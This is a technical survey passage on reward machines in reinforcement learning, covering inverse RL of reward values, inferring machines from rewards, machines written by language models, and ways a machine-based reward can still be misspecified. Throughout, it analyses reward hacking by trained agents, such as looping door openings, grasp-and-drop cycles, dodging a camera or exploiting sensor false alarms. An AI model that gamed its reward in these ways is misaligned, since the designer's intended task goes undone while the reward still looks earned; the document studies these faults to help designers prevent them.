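Zhou and Li derive these terms from Bayes' rule. They ask which machine is most likely, given that a discriminator based on it labels the expert's and the agent's trajectories correctly:

p(l | correct labels) ∝ p(correct labels | l) × p(l)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last factor, p(l), is the prior, which has the same value for all machines that satisfy the constraints and is zero for the rest. J_con comes from this prior.

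The approach is hierarchical because it has an extra layer between the machine and the labels. Zhou and Li treat the reward that the discriminator uses as a noisy copy of the machine's reward, with random noise ε from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An exact calculation would have to cover every possible noisy reward. They use f to obtain a lower bound instead:

log p(correct labels | l) ≥ max over f of { E[J_adv] − E[KL(p_f, p_l)] }

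The first average is over the noise, which the discriminator adds to f. In the second, p_f and p_l are the distributions of noisy rewards around f and around the machine's reward. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. Zhou and Li reduce this divergence to the squared error in J_soft.

The two objectives are then:

- For the neural reward f, maximise E[J_adv] − J_soft.
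- For the sampler q, minimise J_soft + η × J_con.

The weight η (eta) is 100 million in the experiments, so breaking a constraint incurs a very large penalty. A small additional term helps keep q from narrowing the search too early.

Zhou and Li prove that the noise doesn't remove the usual solution of adversarial IRL, in which f equals log π_E and the agent's policy equals the expert's. But the proof doesn't cover the holes, and it assumes that the agent trains against f, whereas in the algorithm the agent trains on the machine's rewards. So the algorithm isn't guaranteed to find values under which the expert's policy is the best one. It compares the expert only with what the agent has done so far, while the definition of IRL requires a comparison with every other policy. A profitable loop that the agent hasn't found yet therefore has no effect on the values.

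### One round of training

The algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy and records the trajectories.
2. The machine scores those trajectories, using the means of q as the values of the holes.
3. The agent improves its policy with those rewards, using an ordinary method such as PPO.
4. The sampler draws 16 sets of values, and the algorithm works out the machine's rewards for each.
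5. The neural reward f moves towards separating the expert's steps from the agent's, while staying close to the machine's rewards.
6. The sampler q moves towards values that agree with f and satisfy the constraints.

The output is both a trained policy and a filled-in machine, which a designer can use to train other agents.

### What the fitted values measure

The neural reward tends towards log π_E, which measures how likely the expert is to take an action, not how much the action contributes to the task. Log probabilities are never positive, but the machine gives zero reward on most steps and a positive reward for progress. The algorithm therefore shifts the machine's rewards by a learned constant before comparing them with f. The agent's rewards don't include this shift.

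The following invented example shows roughly what values would result in DoorKey if f exactly equaled log π_E. It assumes that the expert takes an ordinary step, such as a turn, with a typical probability of 0.4.

| Event | Probability that the expert does it when possible | Logarithm | Difference from an ordinary step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | 0.40 | −0.92 | 0 |
| Reaching the goal | 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.91 |
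| Unlocking the door | 0.90 | −0.11 | 0.81 |
| Picking up the key | 0.90 | −0.11 | 0.81 |
| Dropping the key unused | 0.01 | −4.61 | −3.69 |
| Closing the door | 0.01 | −4.61 | −3.69 |

Picking up the key and dropping it again lowers the total reward by 2.88, so the agent gains nothing by repeating this loop. The expert almost never undoes its progress, so actions that do so get large penalties even without a constraint. But reaching the goal gives barely more reward than unlocking the door, although only reaching the goal completes the task. The real algorithm also pulls f towards the machine, so its values will differ from these.

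### Tests in small and large grids

Zhou and Li tested the algorithm on an 8×8 DoorKey, a 7×7 KeyCorridor and a two-room ObstructedMaze, with ten demonstrations per task. The algorithm trained its agent with either PPO or AGAC, which adds bonuses for exploration. For comparison, they trained agents with PPO, AGAC and RIDE on the default reward, which is given only for finishing the task. RIDE adds bonuses for actions that have a large impact on the environment. They also trained agents with GAIL and GAN-GCL on the demonstrations.

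| Method | Saw demonstrations? | Had the designer's machine? | Result in the small grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO and AGAC | No | No | Lower returns, or more steps needed, than the same method with the learned machine |
| RIDE | No | No | Returns close to zero in all three tasks |
| GAIL and GAN-GCL | Yes | No | Returns close to zero in all three tasks |
| Zhou and Li's algorithm | Yes | Yes | High returns in all three tasks |

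None of the baselines had the designer's machine, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of learning the values from the benefit of the machine. The machine identifies the important events, counts them and limits the reward for repeating them. GAIL had to learn all this from ten demonstrations, each with a different layout. With so few layouts, a neural discriminator may recognise the expert by where the walls are, which would teach the agent nothing about keys. A fairer test would give GAIL's networks the machine state and the same list of events.

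The more useful comparisons test the learned values in larger grids. Zhou and Li filled the holes in their reward machines using the small DoorKey and KeyCorridor grids, then trained new agents with the completed machines in a 16×16 DoorKey and in 10×10 and 16×16 KeyCorridors. They report that these agents reached higher returns in significantly fewer steps than agents trained with the default reward. For ObstructedMaze, they moved from two rooms to nine and again report better results than with the default reward.

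Such transfer is plausible because the machine's rewards depend on events, such as unlocking a door, and not on particular tiles. Zhou and Li note that in KeyCorridor the learned values set the maximum number of door openings the machine will reward, so the values suit larger grids only if the number of doors doesn't change too much. All the transfer tests kept the same controls and rules, so they don't cover the changes in dynamics that worried Fu and colleagues.

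However, in a separate experiment on a larger KeyCorridor, described in the appendix, Zhou and Li report that an agent with the learned machine needed about as many steps to do well as an agent with the default reward. Both agents used AGAC, the best earlier method on this task. Any reduction in steps from using the machine may therefore depend a lot on the grid and the learning method.

### What average return leaves out

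Zhou and Li report their results as learning curves of average return under the default reward. The agent trains on the machine's reward, so the default reward provides an independent check. An agent that opened doors forever would score zero under it.

Different behaviour can also produce the same average. In DoorKey, an average of 0.8 could mean that every episode succeeds after about 22% of the time limit, or that 84% of episodes succeed after about 6% of the limit and the rest never finish. The curves don't show what the agent does in failed episodes, when it might be lost or might be collecting rewards for opening doors. Zhou and Li introduce their machines as a remedy for undesired behaviour as well as slow learning, but they didn't count how often their agents repeated a subtask for reward, with or without the machine's limits. Their experiments are therefore much better evidence about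 sample efficiency than about reward hacking.

Nor do they list the values that the algorithm learned, so a reader can't check whether any loop still paid.

### How much do the demonstrations contribute?

When Zhou and Li reduced the number of demonstrations from ten to one, the algorithm still reached an average return of 0.8 in DoorKey and KeyCorridor and 0.7 in ObstructedMaze, in about as many steps as before. They note that such efficiency is not unusual in IRL and that GAIL achieves something similar in some control tasks.

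One demonstration of DoorKey seems to provide very little information for learning the five reward values, because it contains only a few events that the machine recognises: the expert picks up a key, unlocks a door and reaches the goal. The agent's trajectories also provide information, since they contain many actions that the expert didn't take, such as dropping the key. The designer's constraints may supply much of the remaining information.

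Zhou and Li tested whether the constraints were enough without demonstrations by training agents with random reward values that satisfied the constraints. They tried three random sets of values in each of two larger grids. In the 16×16 DoorKey, the random values helped somewhat, but the learned values did much better. In the larger KeyCorridor, agents with random values learned nothing useful.

This is the best evidence that the learned values matter, since both groups of agents had the same machine. It doesn't show that values chosen by a careful designer would do as badly as random ones. Zhou and Li produced the random values using only the constraint penalty, which has no effect once every constraint holds. The resulting values probably lie near the edge of what the constraints allow, where opening a door might earn almost as much as picking up the target. A designer would be unlikely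 to choose such values. The hand-set values for KeyCorridor from the previous section are a more realistic comparison. They also did worse than the learned ones, but Zhou and Li report only two sets.

### Fewer constraints

With all the constraints removed, the algorithm still found good values from the demonstrations in DoorKey, although it needed more steps. It did not reach high returns in KeyCorridor or ObstructedMaze without them.

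Zhou and Li then restored only the simplest constraints, which fix the sign of each value. For example, the reward for opening a door must not be negative, and the reward for closing one must not be positive. They left out all constraints that compare values, including those that stop the agent from gaining reward by picking up and dropping a key. Returns in both tasks recovered to about the same level as with the full set, and KeyCorridor took fewer steps. Zhou and Li suggest that the full set had excluded some good values.

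The table of invented values gives one possible reason. If the expert rarely undoes its progress, the learned penalties are large enough to make the loops unprofitable. The same values would violate the KeyCorridor constraint ?₅ − ?₈ ≤ ?₂ if opening a door were worth about as much as picking up the key, because the left side would be 4.5 and the right side 0.81. The guard would then fail at the first opening, and the agent would earn nothing for opening doors before it found the key. An agent might still learn well with such values, but the designer's scheme of rewarding it in advance would not contribute. Without the learned values, we can't tell whether this happened.

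The constraints that compare reward values are still worth having for safety. They rule out certain loops in every environment, whereas a penalty learned from demonstrations depends on what the expert and the agent happened to do.

### Choosing a machine on a small grid

Learning the reward values doesn't correct a poor choice of machine. A designer who picked an ObstructedMaze machine by its results in the two-room maze would have chosen the one that revises past rewards, which did worst in the nine-room maze.

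Zhou and Li used one of the simpler machines for their main result in the large maze. If they chose it after seeing how all three performed there, the result somewhat overstates how well the method works. They also reported only the better of the agents with and without memory, which could inflate the result too, though they did the same for the baselines. The choice of machine probably didn't create the advantage over the default reward, because in the 2021 experiments a program that revised past rewards in the same way also beat the default reward in the nine-room maze.

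### Two papers, different results

The 2021 and 2022 experiments used the same three tasks and very similar rewards, so they are the closest thing to a replication. Their main findings agree, but several details differ.

| Test | 2021 reward programs | 2022 symbolic reward machines |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer demonstrations in ObstructedMaze | Six were about as good as ten, but results dropped sharply below that | One was enough |
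| DoorKey without constraints | About as fast as PPO with the default reward | High returns, but slower than with constraints |
| KeyCorridor with sign constraints only | Less stable than with the full set | Similar returns to the full set, in fewer steps |
| KeyCorridor with random values | Slower than with the default reward | No useful learning |

The new algorithm may explain the better results with one demonstration. It can't explain the last row, because random values aren't learned from demonstrations. Differences in the random values, or variation between training runs, are more likely causes. With only three random sets per task, either could easily make the difference between slow learning and no learning.

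In the DoorKey result from 2021, ten demonstrations and a designer's program used together without constraints gave no clear advantage over the plain sparse reward.

No independent group appears to have repeated either set of experiments. Krug and Neider criticise the 2022 method but don't test it.

### Later work on inferred rewards

Zhou and Li later argued, in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), that a reward can fit the demonstrations well and still miss the purpose of the task, so an agent trained on it may hack it. They also proved that learning from a few representative trajectories can, with high probability, lead to a policy that falls far short under the expert's real reward. One demonstration was enough in MiniGrid, where the designer's machine supplied most of the reward's structure, but the later work suggests that this won't hold for IRL in general.

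Their new method, PAGAR, needs no reward machine. It keeps a set of candidate rewards instead of choosing the one that fits best. A reward belongs to the set if the best policy under it beats the expert by no more than a chosen margin. With a margin of 1, for example, the reward of 0.1 per door opening would not qualify, because the endless loop beats the expert by about 4.

The agent then looks for a policy that does reasonably well under every candidate. For each reward r, the regret of a policy π is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy:

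Regret(π, r) = max J_r(π′) − J_r(π)

where J_r is the value under r, and the maximum is over all policies π′. PAGAR chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose there are two candidate rewards, and the best possible value under each is 10. One policy scores 10 under the first and 2 under the second, so its largest regret is 8. Another scores 8 under both, so its largest regret is only 2, and PAGAR prefers it. In practice, the algorithm trains a second policy, the antagonist, to estimate the best possible value, and searches for the reward under which the agent falls furthest behind it.

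PAGAR outperformed standard imitation methods on complex tasks with few demonstrations and when the environment changed. It reduces the danger of relying on a single wrong reward, but its large set of neural rewards is practically impossible to inspect, whereas a designer can read a symbolic reward machine with eight numbers. Its estimate of the best possible value also depends on how good the antagonist is, so a faulty reward may stay in the set if training never finds its loophole.

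In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) infer more of the machine from an expert's demonstrations, including all the transitions and rewards of an ordinary reward machine. They assume the expert chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(αQ), where Q is the action's value under the expert's reward and α measures how reliably the expert picks good actions. In their experiments α is 50, so an action whose value is 0.02 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

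The algorithm starts with a random machine and repeatedly makes random changes to some of its transitions and rewards. It always accepts a change that makes the machine explain the demonstrations better, and it sometimes accepts one that makes it explain them worse, so that the search doesn't get stuck. Over time it makes smaller changes and accepts fewer bad ones. This method is called simulated annealing. The algorithm also favours simple machines, in which most events give no reward and don't change the machine's state.

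Topper and colleagues tested it in three small grid worlds. In the first, the agent had to reach a charging station, drying off beforehand if it got wet. The second was the coffee task. The third was the same task, except that one coffee machine made weak coffee, which earned 1 on delivery, and the other made strong coffee, which earned 2.

| Task | Demonstrations | Average reward of the expert | Average reward of the trained agent |
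|---|---|---|---|
| Recharging | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Coffee | 100 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Two kinds of coffee | 300 | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The agents matched or beat the expert, whose actions were deliberately imperfect. In the last task, the expert often didn't deliver the strong coffee, but the agent learned to deliver it every time, which it could not have done by copying the expert.

The method needs far more demonstrations than Zhou and Li's, even though its tasks are much easier. The designer no longer specifies how the machine moves between states, but must still supply the environment's transition probabilities, the labelling function, the number of machine states and the list of possible reward values.

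More data would not remove all the uncertainty, because different reward machines can lead to the same behaviour. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* shows that even an expert's complete policy, covering every reachable history of events, only narrows the machine down to a class of equivalent ones.

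## Can the machine be learned or generated instead of written by hand?

An agent can infer a reward machine from the rewards it receives while it learns, without an expert's demonstrations. Language models can also write one from a plain-language description of the task.

### Guessing a machine and correcting it

Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called JIRP. The agent sees the environment state, the events from a labelling function and the rewards, but not the machine that produces those rewards. The method works as follows:

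1. The algorithm guesses a reward machine.
2. The agent runs an episode and learns with QRM, as if the guess were right.
3. The algorithm compares the rewards the agent received with those the guessed machine gives for the same events. If they differ anywhere, it stores the episode as a counterexample.
4. After a counterexample, it replaces the guess with the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards in every stored episode. Training then continues from step 2.

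In the coffee task, suppose the first guess is a machine with one state that never gives a reward. The robot happens to visit the office, find coffee and return to the office, and earns rewards of 0, 0 and 1. No machine with one state fits this episode, because visiting the office earned 0 the first time and 1 the second. If we ignore steps without events, two machines with two states do fit. Getting coffee changes the state in the correct one, while in the other the first visit to the office changes it, so any second visit earns 1. If the algorithm picks the wrong machine, the robot may soon visit the office twice without coffee and earn nothing, which rules that machine out.

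The algorithm looks for the smallest machine because a large one can memorise the data. A machine with a separate state for every step of every stored episode would always fit the data but predict nothing about new episodes. Finding the smallest machine is computationally hard. Xu and colleagues show that deciding whether any machine with at most k states fits the data is NP-complete, so the search can become very slow as counterexamples accumulate. They write the question as a logical formula for k = 1, then k = 2, and so on, and give each formula to a SAT solver, which searches for true-or-false values that satisfy it.

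They prove that JIRP converges to an optimal policy with probability 1 if it always finds the smallest machine and the episodes are long enough. The length the proof requires is

2^(|M| + 1) × (|A| + 1) − 1

steps, where |M| is the number of environment states and |A| the number of machine states. For an office with 100 tiles and a machine with three states, that is about 10³¹ steps. The experiments used episodes of 100 to 1,000 steps. They also used a faster inference method, which starts from a machine that memorises the data and merges its states for as long as the result still fits. This method doesn't always find the smallest machine, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

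JIRP still did well. In one task, a simulated car had to reach a destination while obeying right-of-way rules at junctions. The agent learned an optimal policy within 100,000 steps, while two other methods earned almost no reward in two million. One of them was Q-learning with a memory of which events had occurred, but not their order. JIRP also learned optimal policies within 150,000 steps in the office world and 400,000 in a Minecraft-like grid. The other methods reached only 60% and 50% of the best average reward there, even with more steps.

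JIRP does not shorten the wait for the first reward, though. Until the agent earns a reward, a machine that always gives zero fits every episode, and the agent has nothing to guide its exploration. In the earlier example of a four-step task with a reward only at the end, the wait lasted about 10,000 episodes.

### Learning guards from raw states

JIRP still needs a labelling function. Krug and Neider adapt its loop to their 2026 SRM, whose guards read the environment state directly.

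In their basic algorithm, QSRM, the designer supplies the machine. After each step, QSRM finds, for each machine state, the guard that the new environment state satisfies. It then makes the same updates as QRM.

LSRM extends this to an unknown machine. It starts with a one-state machine and trains the agent with QSRM until the environment's rewards contradict the machine. It then stores the trajectory, searches for the smallest machine that fits all the stored trajectories, and starts training again with the new machine.

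An SMT solver, which can handle numbers as well as true-or-false values, does the search. It has to decide which transitions exist, what reward each one gives, and which state the machine is in at each step of each stored trajectory. Its answer must meet four conditions:

- No environment state satisfies the guards of two different transitions from the same machine state.
- The machine starts in its initial state and is in exactly one state at a time.
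- Every transition it takes leads to the correct next state and gives the reward that the agent observed.
- Every step of every stored trajectory satisfies the guard of some transition.

If no machine with one state meets these conditions, the solver tries two states, then three. The guards of the resulting machine may not cover every environment state. For each uncovered state, LSRM adds a transition that keeps the machine in its current state and gives zero reward.

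There are two versions of the algorithm. In LSRM with given formulas, the user lists the possible guards and the solver chooses among them. This requires much of the knowledge that a labelling function would. In LSRM with formula templates, the user supplies only the general form of a guard, and the solver also finds the numbers. The experiments used boxes:

b₁ ≤ x < b₂ ∧ b₃ ≤ y < b₄

The solver chooses the four edges of the box, and can also use the box's negation, which covers everything outside it. The user sets the number of guards per machine state.

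Boxes with unknown edges might overlap, and having the solver check every possible position for overlaps would slow it down greatly. Krug and Neider avoid this check by letting a guard hold only if its own template is true and all the other templates in the same machine state are false. Two guards can therefore never hold at once.

### One learned guard

In one of the tasks, a robot has to visit the left inner office, then the right one, and then return to its starting point. In the version with a continuous floor, the true guard for the left office is

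5 ≤ x < 6 ∧ 5 ≤ y < 6

The edges that Krug and Neider report for the learned machine correspond to this guard:

4.99995 ≤ x < 6.00046 ∧ 5.00201 ≤ y < 6.0000005

The solver's values need not be round numbers. Suppose the robot earned a reward at x = 5.2 and nothing at x = 4.8, with y well inside the office both times. Any left edge above 4.8 and up to 5.2 fits these two observations. Each further contradiction near the edge narrows the range.

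The learned and true boxes differ only in thin strips along their edges, with a total area of about 0.0025 of a tile on a floor of 165 tiles. (The paper's formula describes only the corners where two strips meet, but boxes with these edges also differ along the rest of the strips.) If the robot entered one of these strips before its first reward, the observed reward would differ from the machine's, and LSRM would correct the machine.

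### Guarantees and experiments

Krug and Neider prove that both versions of LSRM converge to a machine that gives the same rewards as the environment on every trajectory that can occur. They converge because, if a machine's rewards differ from the environment's on some possible trajectory, the agent eventually encounters and stores that trajectory, and the next machine has to reproduce its rewards.

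The theorem requires that the agent observe every possible sequence of states infinitely often and that the formulas or templates be able to express the true guards. A single box can't describe a round room, for example. If both conditions hold and the environment is finite, the agent also converges to an optimal policy under the usual conditions for Q-learning.

The guarantee of an optimal policy doesn't extend to the neural versions, which Krug and Neider use in continuous environments. These combine function approximation, off-policy learning and bootstrapping (updating one estimate using another). This combination, known as the deadly triad, can prevent the estimates from converging even if the machine is exactly right. The condition on state sequences is also hard to meet on a continuous floor, where a robot may never pass through exactly the same positions twice.

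The experiments used two office tasks, each in a discrete and a continuous version, and the task with the car and two mountains, a modified version of the standard Mountain Car test. Krug and Neider regularly paused training, ran the current policy 20 times without random exploration, and averaged the last ten of these scores.

| Method | Machine | Discrete office | Continuous environments |
|---|---|---|---|
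| QRM | Given, with a labelling function | Optimal | Good, below the optimum |
| QSRM | Given | Identical to QRM | Identical to QRM's neural version |
| LSRM, given formulas | Learned | Optimal | Good, below the optimum |
| LSRM, templates | Learned | Optimal | Good, below the optimum |

The shortfall in the continuous environments probably comes from the neural networks, because agents that had the true machine fell short too.

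For the task with the two inner offices, Krug and Neider also compared the learned machines with the true one. In the discrete version, both learned machines gave the same rewards as the true machine on every trajectory that could occur. On the continuous floor, the machine learned from given formulas did too, but the one with learned boxes gave different rewards in the strips described above. The machines learned from given formulas had one state fewer than the true machine, which has an extra state after the final reward, when the episode is already over.

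These results are encouraging, but they cover only inputs of two numbers. DoorKey's input has three numbers for each of the 49 visible tiles, so one box would have 294 edges. Even then, it couldn't express "an open door is somewhere in view", because a box restricts each tile separately.

### A faulty reward gives a faulty machine

JIRP and LSRM both treat the environment's reward as correct. If a guessed machine left out a fault in that reward, the algorithm would record a contradiction and put the fault back. These methods can speed up learning once the first rewards arrive, but they can't correct a reward that favours the wrong behaviour.

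They can make such a fault easier to see. Suppose a programmer gives 0.1 for each door opening and 1 for reaching the goal, and that the environment state includes a variable d, which is 1 while the door is open and 0 while it is closed. Apart from the transitions that change nothing, LSRM could learn this machine:

| Machine state | Guard | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | d = 1 | q₁ | 0.1 |
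| q₁ | d = 0 | q₀ | 0 |
| q₁ | d = 1, and the agent is at the goal | End | 1 |

A reader can add up the rewards from q₀ to q₁ and back and get 0.1, so the agent can earn reward forever without reaching the goal. A program can run the same check on every loop in a larger machine. This could help someone who has inherited an environment and can't easily read its reward code. But until someone changes the reward, an agent trained with the learned machine will still tend to keep opening and closing the door, and may learn to do so sooner.

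The learned machine also covers only what the agent has experienced. LSRM assigns zero reward to environment states that no guard covers, so a loophole that no agent has found yet doesn't appear in the machine. Omissions are even harder to spot, because if the programmer forgot to penalise broken vases, the learned machine will have no guard about vases and the reader has to notice its absence.

The stages in a learned machine may not match the designer's idea of the task either. In the driving experiment, JIRP found a machine with a different structure from the true one, although both gave the same rewards on every sequence of events that could occur. That is enough to train an agent, but the designer might struggle to recognise the traffic rules in the learned machine.

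### What behaviour can identify

A machine inferred from an expert's behaviour can avoid the programmer's mistake, because the expert isn't following the programmed reward.

But behaviour reveals less about the reward values. No demonstration can show whether the goal is worth 1 or 2, whereas an agent that receives the reward knows after one success. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* showed that even an expert's complete policy is consistent with a class of equivalent machines. Some of these machines may reward progress at every stage and others only at the end, so they can differ greatly in how fast a new agent learns from them.

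*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) covers the case where the data are sequences of environment states rather than events. It treats a reward machine and its labelling function as a pair, which adds another ambiguity. If we swap the names "coffee" and "mail" in both, every trajectory earns the same reward as before. We can't tell from states and actions alone which name is right, so a person has to work out what each event means before the machine is readable.

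### Machines written by language models

A language model can generate the machine from a written description of the task, without an existing reward or an expert's demonstrations. Some systems still use a reward to check the result. *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a system in which a language model writes an automaton for the task. If the automaton conflicts with the true reward machine, the system adjusts the prompt to get a more accurate automaton. Like JIRP, this system would treat a fault in the true machine as correct.

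*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest figures on accuracy. It used Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, to write machines for 12 tasks in a grid world, a simulated robot workspace and a 3D room. In one task, the agent had to collect six objects, red ones first, then blue, then green. Ten times per task, the model listed the events it would need and then wrote the machine. A program compared each result with a machine written by an expert.

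| Events | How the model wrote the machine | Matches with the expert's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the model | As separate machines for independent subtasks | 114 of 120 |
| Chosen by the expert | As separate machines for independent subtasks | 120 of 120 |
| Chosen by the expert | As one machine for the whole task | 87 of 120 |

When the model wrote a single machine, it failed all ten times on each of three robot tasks, such as opening both a drawer and a window. The robot can do the parts of these tasks in different orders, so a single machine needs a state for each combination of finished and unfinished parts. The model did better when it wrote a small machine for each part and a program multiplied them together. The six failures in the first row were malformed machines, for example with two transitions that could apply at once. A program can detect that kind of error before training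 starts.

But the comparison covered only which event sequences of up to 15 steps complete the task, and ignored the reward values. A machine with the right stages would have passed even if an agent could collect extra reward by repeating a loop. Parac, Ardon and colleagues also trained their agents on the expert's machines, so the agents' high success rates don't measure how well the generated ones work.

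In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained agents on generated machines. They used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to write each machine, the code for its labelling function and a short instruction for each state. A second model criticised each draft, and a person could step in. On three hard MiniGrid tasks, including KeyCorridor, agents with these machines came close to the highest possible reward, while agents with the default reward or an exploration bonus learned nothing.

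People had to correct several of the machines:

| Environment | Who checked or corrected the machine | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | A person confirmed it after three rounds | Nothing found |
| UnlockPickup | A person corrected it | It ignored the agent dropping the key |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | The critic model | No human correction |
| KeyCorridor | A person advised changes | The reward was too sparse |
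| Craftium, a Minecraft-like world | The critic model | No human correction |
| Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks | A person rescaled the rewards | The arm grasped the object but didn't move it to the goal |
| XLand-MiniGrid, 1,000 grid tasks | Another language model | No human correction |

Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared several open models on XLand-MiniGrid and found that larger ones wrote correct machines much more often. They counted a machine as correct if the judging model approved it, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with an expert's machine. Today's models are much stronger than those tested, so the error rates are probably out of date.

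Some of the published machines have faults that these checks missed. The KeyCorridor machine refers to a purple door and a red door, so it doesn't suit layouts with other colours. The Craftium machine assigns the rewards for stone, iron and diamond to transitions that don't exist. As printed, it rewards only wood, but the agent reportedly learned the whole sequence, so the code may have read the list differently.

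The machine for Meta-World has a more serious fault, a loop that earns reward:

| What the robot arm does | Transition | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Moves close to the object | u₀ to u₁ | 0.20 |
| Grasps it | u₁ to u₂ | 0.40 |
| Drops it | u₂ to u₀ | −0.40 |

Each cycle earns 0.20 before discounting, because dropping the object cancels the reward for grasping it but not the reward for approaching it. Fifteen cycles earn 3.0, while approaching the object, grasping it, bringing it near the goal and finishing the task earns 2.9 from the machine, plus the environment's own reward for success. A penalty of 0.60 for dropping the object would remove the gain from each cycle.

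Creus Castanyer and colleagues instructed the critic model to make sure that the reward values did not allow reward hacking, and a person had adjusted the values by hand. They also state that none of their machines contains a loop with a positive total reward, a condition for their proof that the machine's rewards preserve the best policy. But the printed values create such a loop. The agents still succeeded more often on most of the Meta-World tasks than agents with only the sparse reward, so the loop can't have dominated their training. The machine has five states and fixed rewards, so a short program could have found the problem by adding up the rewards around each loop.

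## What can still go wrong when the reward is written as a machine?

A reward machine fixes one kind of misspecification by letting the reward depend on what has already happened. It is otherwise an ordinary reward function over pairs of environment state and machine state, so the theorem of Skalse and colleagues still applies. For all but trivial rewards, some change of policy raises the machine's reward and lowers the true reward, unless both rewards give the same ranking of all policies.

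To see this in the coffee task, delete the decoration condition from the machine, so that nothing happens when the robot breaks a decoration. The designer still cares about the decorations, so the original machine gives the true reward. Suppose the quickest route takes 10 steps and crosses a decoration, while the shortest clean route takes 14. At gamma 0.9 the returns are:

| Route | Steps | Return from the edited machine | True return |
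|---|---|---|---|
| Through the decoration | 10 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Around it | 14 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For any gamma below 1, the robot breaks decorations whenever that is quicker. With counterfactual experience and automated shaping, it may just learn to do this sooner. In an office where the quickest route is clear, the robot breaks nothing, so a designer who tested the machine only there would approve it.

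### Weights, omissions and narrow measures

Of the three types of fault that Pan and colleagues describe, a machine helps most with misweighting. Suppose the designer puts the decorations back, but with a penalty for each breakage instead of an end to the episode. If the robot breaks the vase on step 5, a penalty of 0.1 leaves the short route worth 0.32, still more than the 0.25 for the longer route. The penalty has to exceed about 0.2 to make the longer route worth more. At gamma 0.99 about 0.04 is enough, and a different floor plan would need a different penalty.

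A symbolic constraint avoids this guesswork. Let ?₁ be the reward for delivery, let ?₂ be the (negative) reward for a breakage, and require ?₁ + ?₂ ≤ 0. The robot breaks the vase before it delivers the coffee, so discounting shrinks the delivery reward more than the penalty. A run with a breakage can therefore never total more than zero, whatever the floor plan or gamma. Demonstrations can add finer information, such as how long a detour an expert will make to spare a vase, but they can only fill a hole that the machine already has.

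Writing the reward as a machine does not fix an ontological fault, where the reward uses the wrong quantity. In the traffic simulation, the agent parked its car on the side road because the proxy measured average speed. A machine that gave reward only when each car arrived would have prevented this, but only because the designer thought to use arrivals. A machine that used the event "traffic is moving fast" would teach the agent the same behavior. In the coffee task, the event "office" stands in for somebody getting a drink, so a robot that empties the cup onto the office carpet still earns a reward of 1.

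Scope faults enter a machine through its events. If the labelling function detects broken decorations with a camera in the main corridor, the robot can learn to take the short cut through the side room, where the camera can't see what it breaks. In a 2026 SRM, the guard for decorations is a list of coordinates, so it doesn't cover a vase added later. Constraints can't fix either fault, because they only compare the numbers attached to events the designer has already named.

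A learned machine can also omit a step because the environment already enforces it. Parac and colleagues imagine an office that the robot can enter only after it has been to the coffee machine. An algorithm that looks for the smallest machine will leave out the coffee step, because "reach the office" fits every run it has seen. The omission is harmless until someone unlocks a second door to the office, which lets the robot collect the reward without getting coffee. One possible fix is to search for event sequences that the machine would accept but the environment can't produce, and to use them as counterexamples. The search needs a maximum sequence length, and the right length depends on the task.

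### Steps in the wrong order

When a task is written as stages, the machine can require them to be done in an unnecessary order. This is a fourth fault, which a plain reward for the final result can't have.

Suppose a robot has to bring coffee and mail to the office. The mail room is 3 steps from the start, the coffee machine is 4 steps beyond it, and the office is 5 steps beyond that. Collecting the mail and then the coffee on the way to the office takes 12 steps. But the designer may write the machine as a chain of states in the order coffee, mail, office. The robot then walks 7 steps past the mail room to the coffee, 4 steps back for the mail and 9 steps to the office, which is 20 steps in all. With gamma at 0.9, this trip earns a discounted reward of 0.14, while the 12-step trip earns nothing, although the designer would have preferred it.

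This is hard to notice, because the robot succeeds every time and just looks a little slow. An impossible order is much easier to catch. If the machine for DoorKey required the agent to unlock the door before picking up the key, no agent would ever earn a reward.

An unnecessary order is tempting partly because the correct machine is larger. In one of Parac and colleagues' water world tasks, the agent must touch a red, a green and a blue ball, with green after red and blue at any time. Three orders are acceptable. A straight chain needs three states before the end but recognises only one of those orders as the balls are touched. The correct machine needs five, for the combinations of red and green progress with blue done or not done. The gap grows quickly when more steps can happen at any time, and Gemma 4 failed on such tasks when it had to write a single machine.

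Using a separate small machine for each independent part of the task helps, because the designer then has to specify an order only where the task has one.

### When the events are wrong

So far we have assumed that the labelling function identifies events correctly. On a real robot, it is a set of sensors or a trained classifier, and it makes mistakes.

Even a good detector can often be wrong when it reports a rare event. Parac and colleagues give the example of an office with 108 tiles, two of which have coffee machines. The detector fires on 99% of visits to a coffee machine and 1% of visits to any other tile. If 10,800 readings are spread evenly over the tiles, it would fire on 198 of the 200 taken at a coffee machine and 106 of the 10,600 taken elsewhere. So when the detector reports coffee, it is right 198 times out of 304, or about 65% of the time.

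A false alarm moves the machine to u₁ while the robot's hands are empty. If the machine also calculates the reward from these readings, the robot can gain reward from the error. Suppose the robot is beside the office with no coffee, and the detector misfires there on 1% of steps. At gamma 0.99, waiting for a false alarm and then stepping into the office is worth about 0.50. Actually fetching coffee is worth less than that if the round trip takes more than about 70 steps, ignoring false alarms along the way. A systematic error is worse, because if the classifier always mistakes a brown rug for the coffee machine, the robot only has to learn where the rug is.

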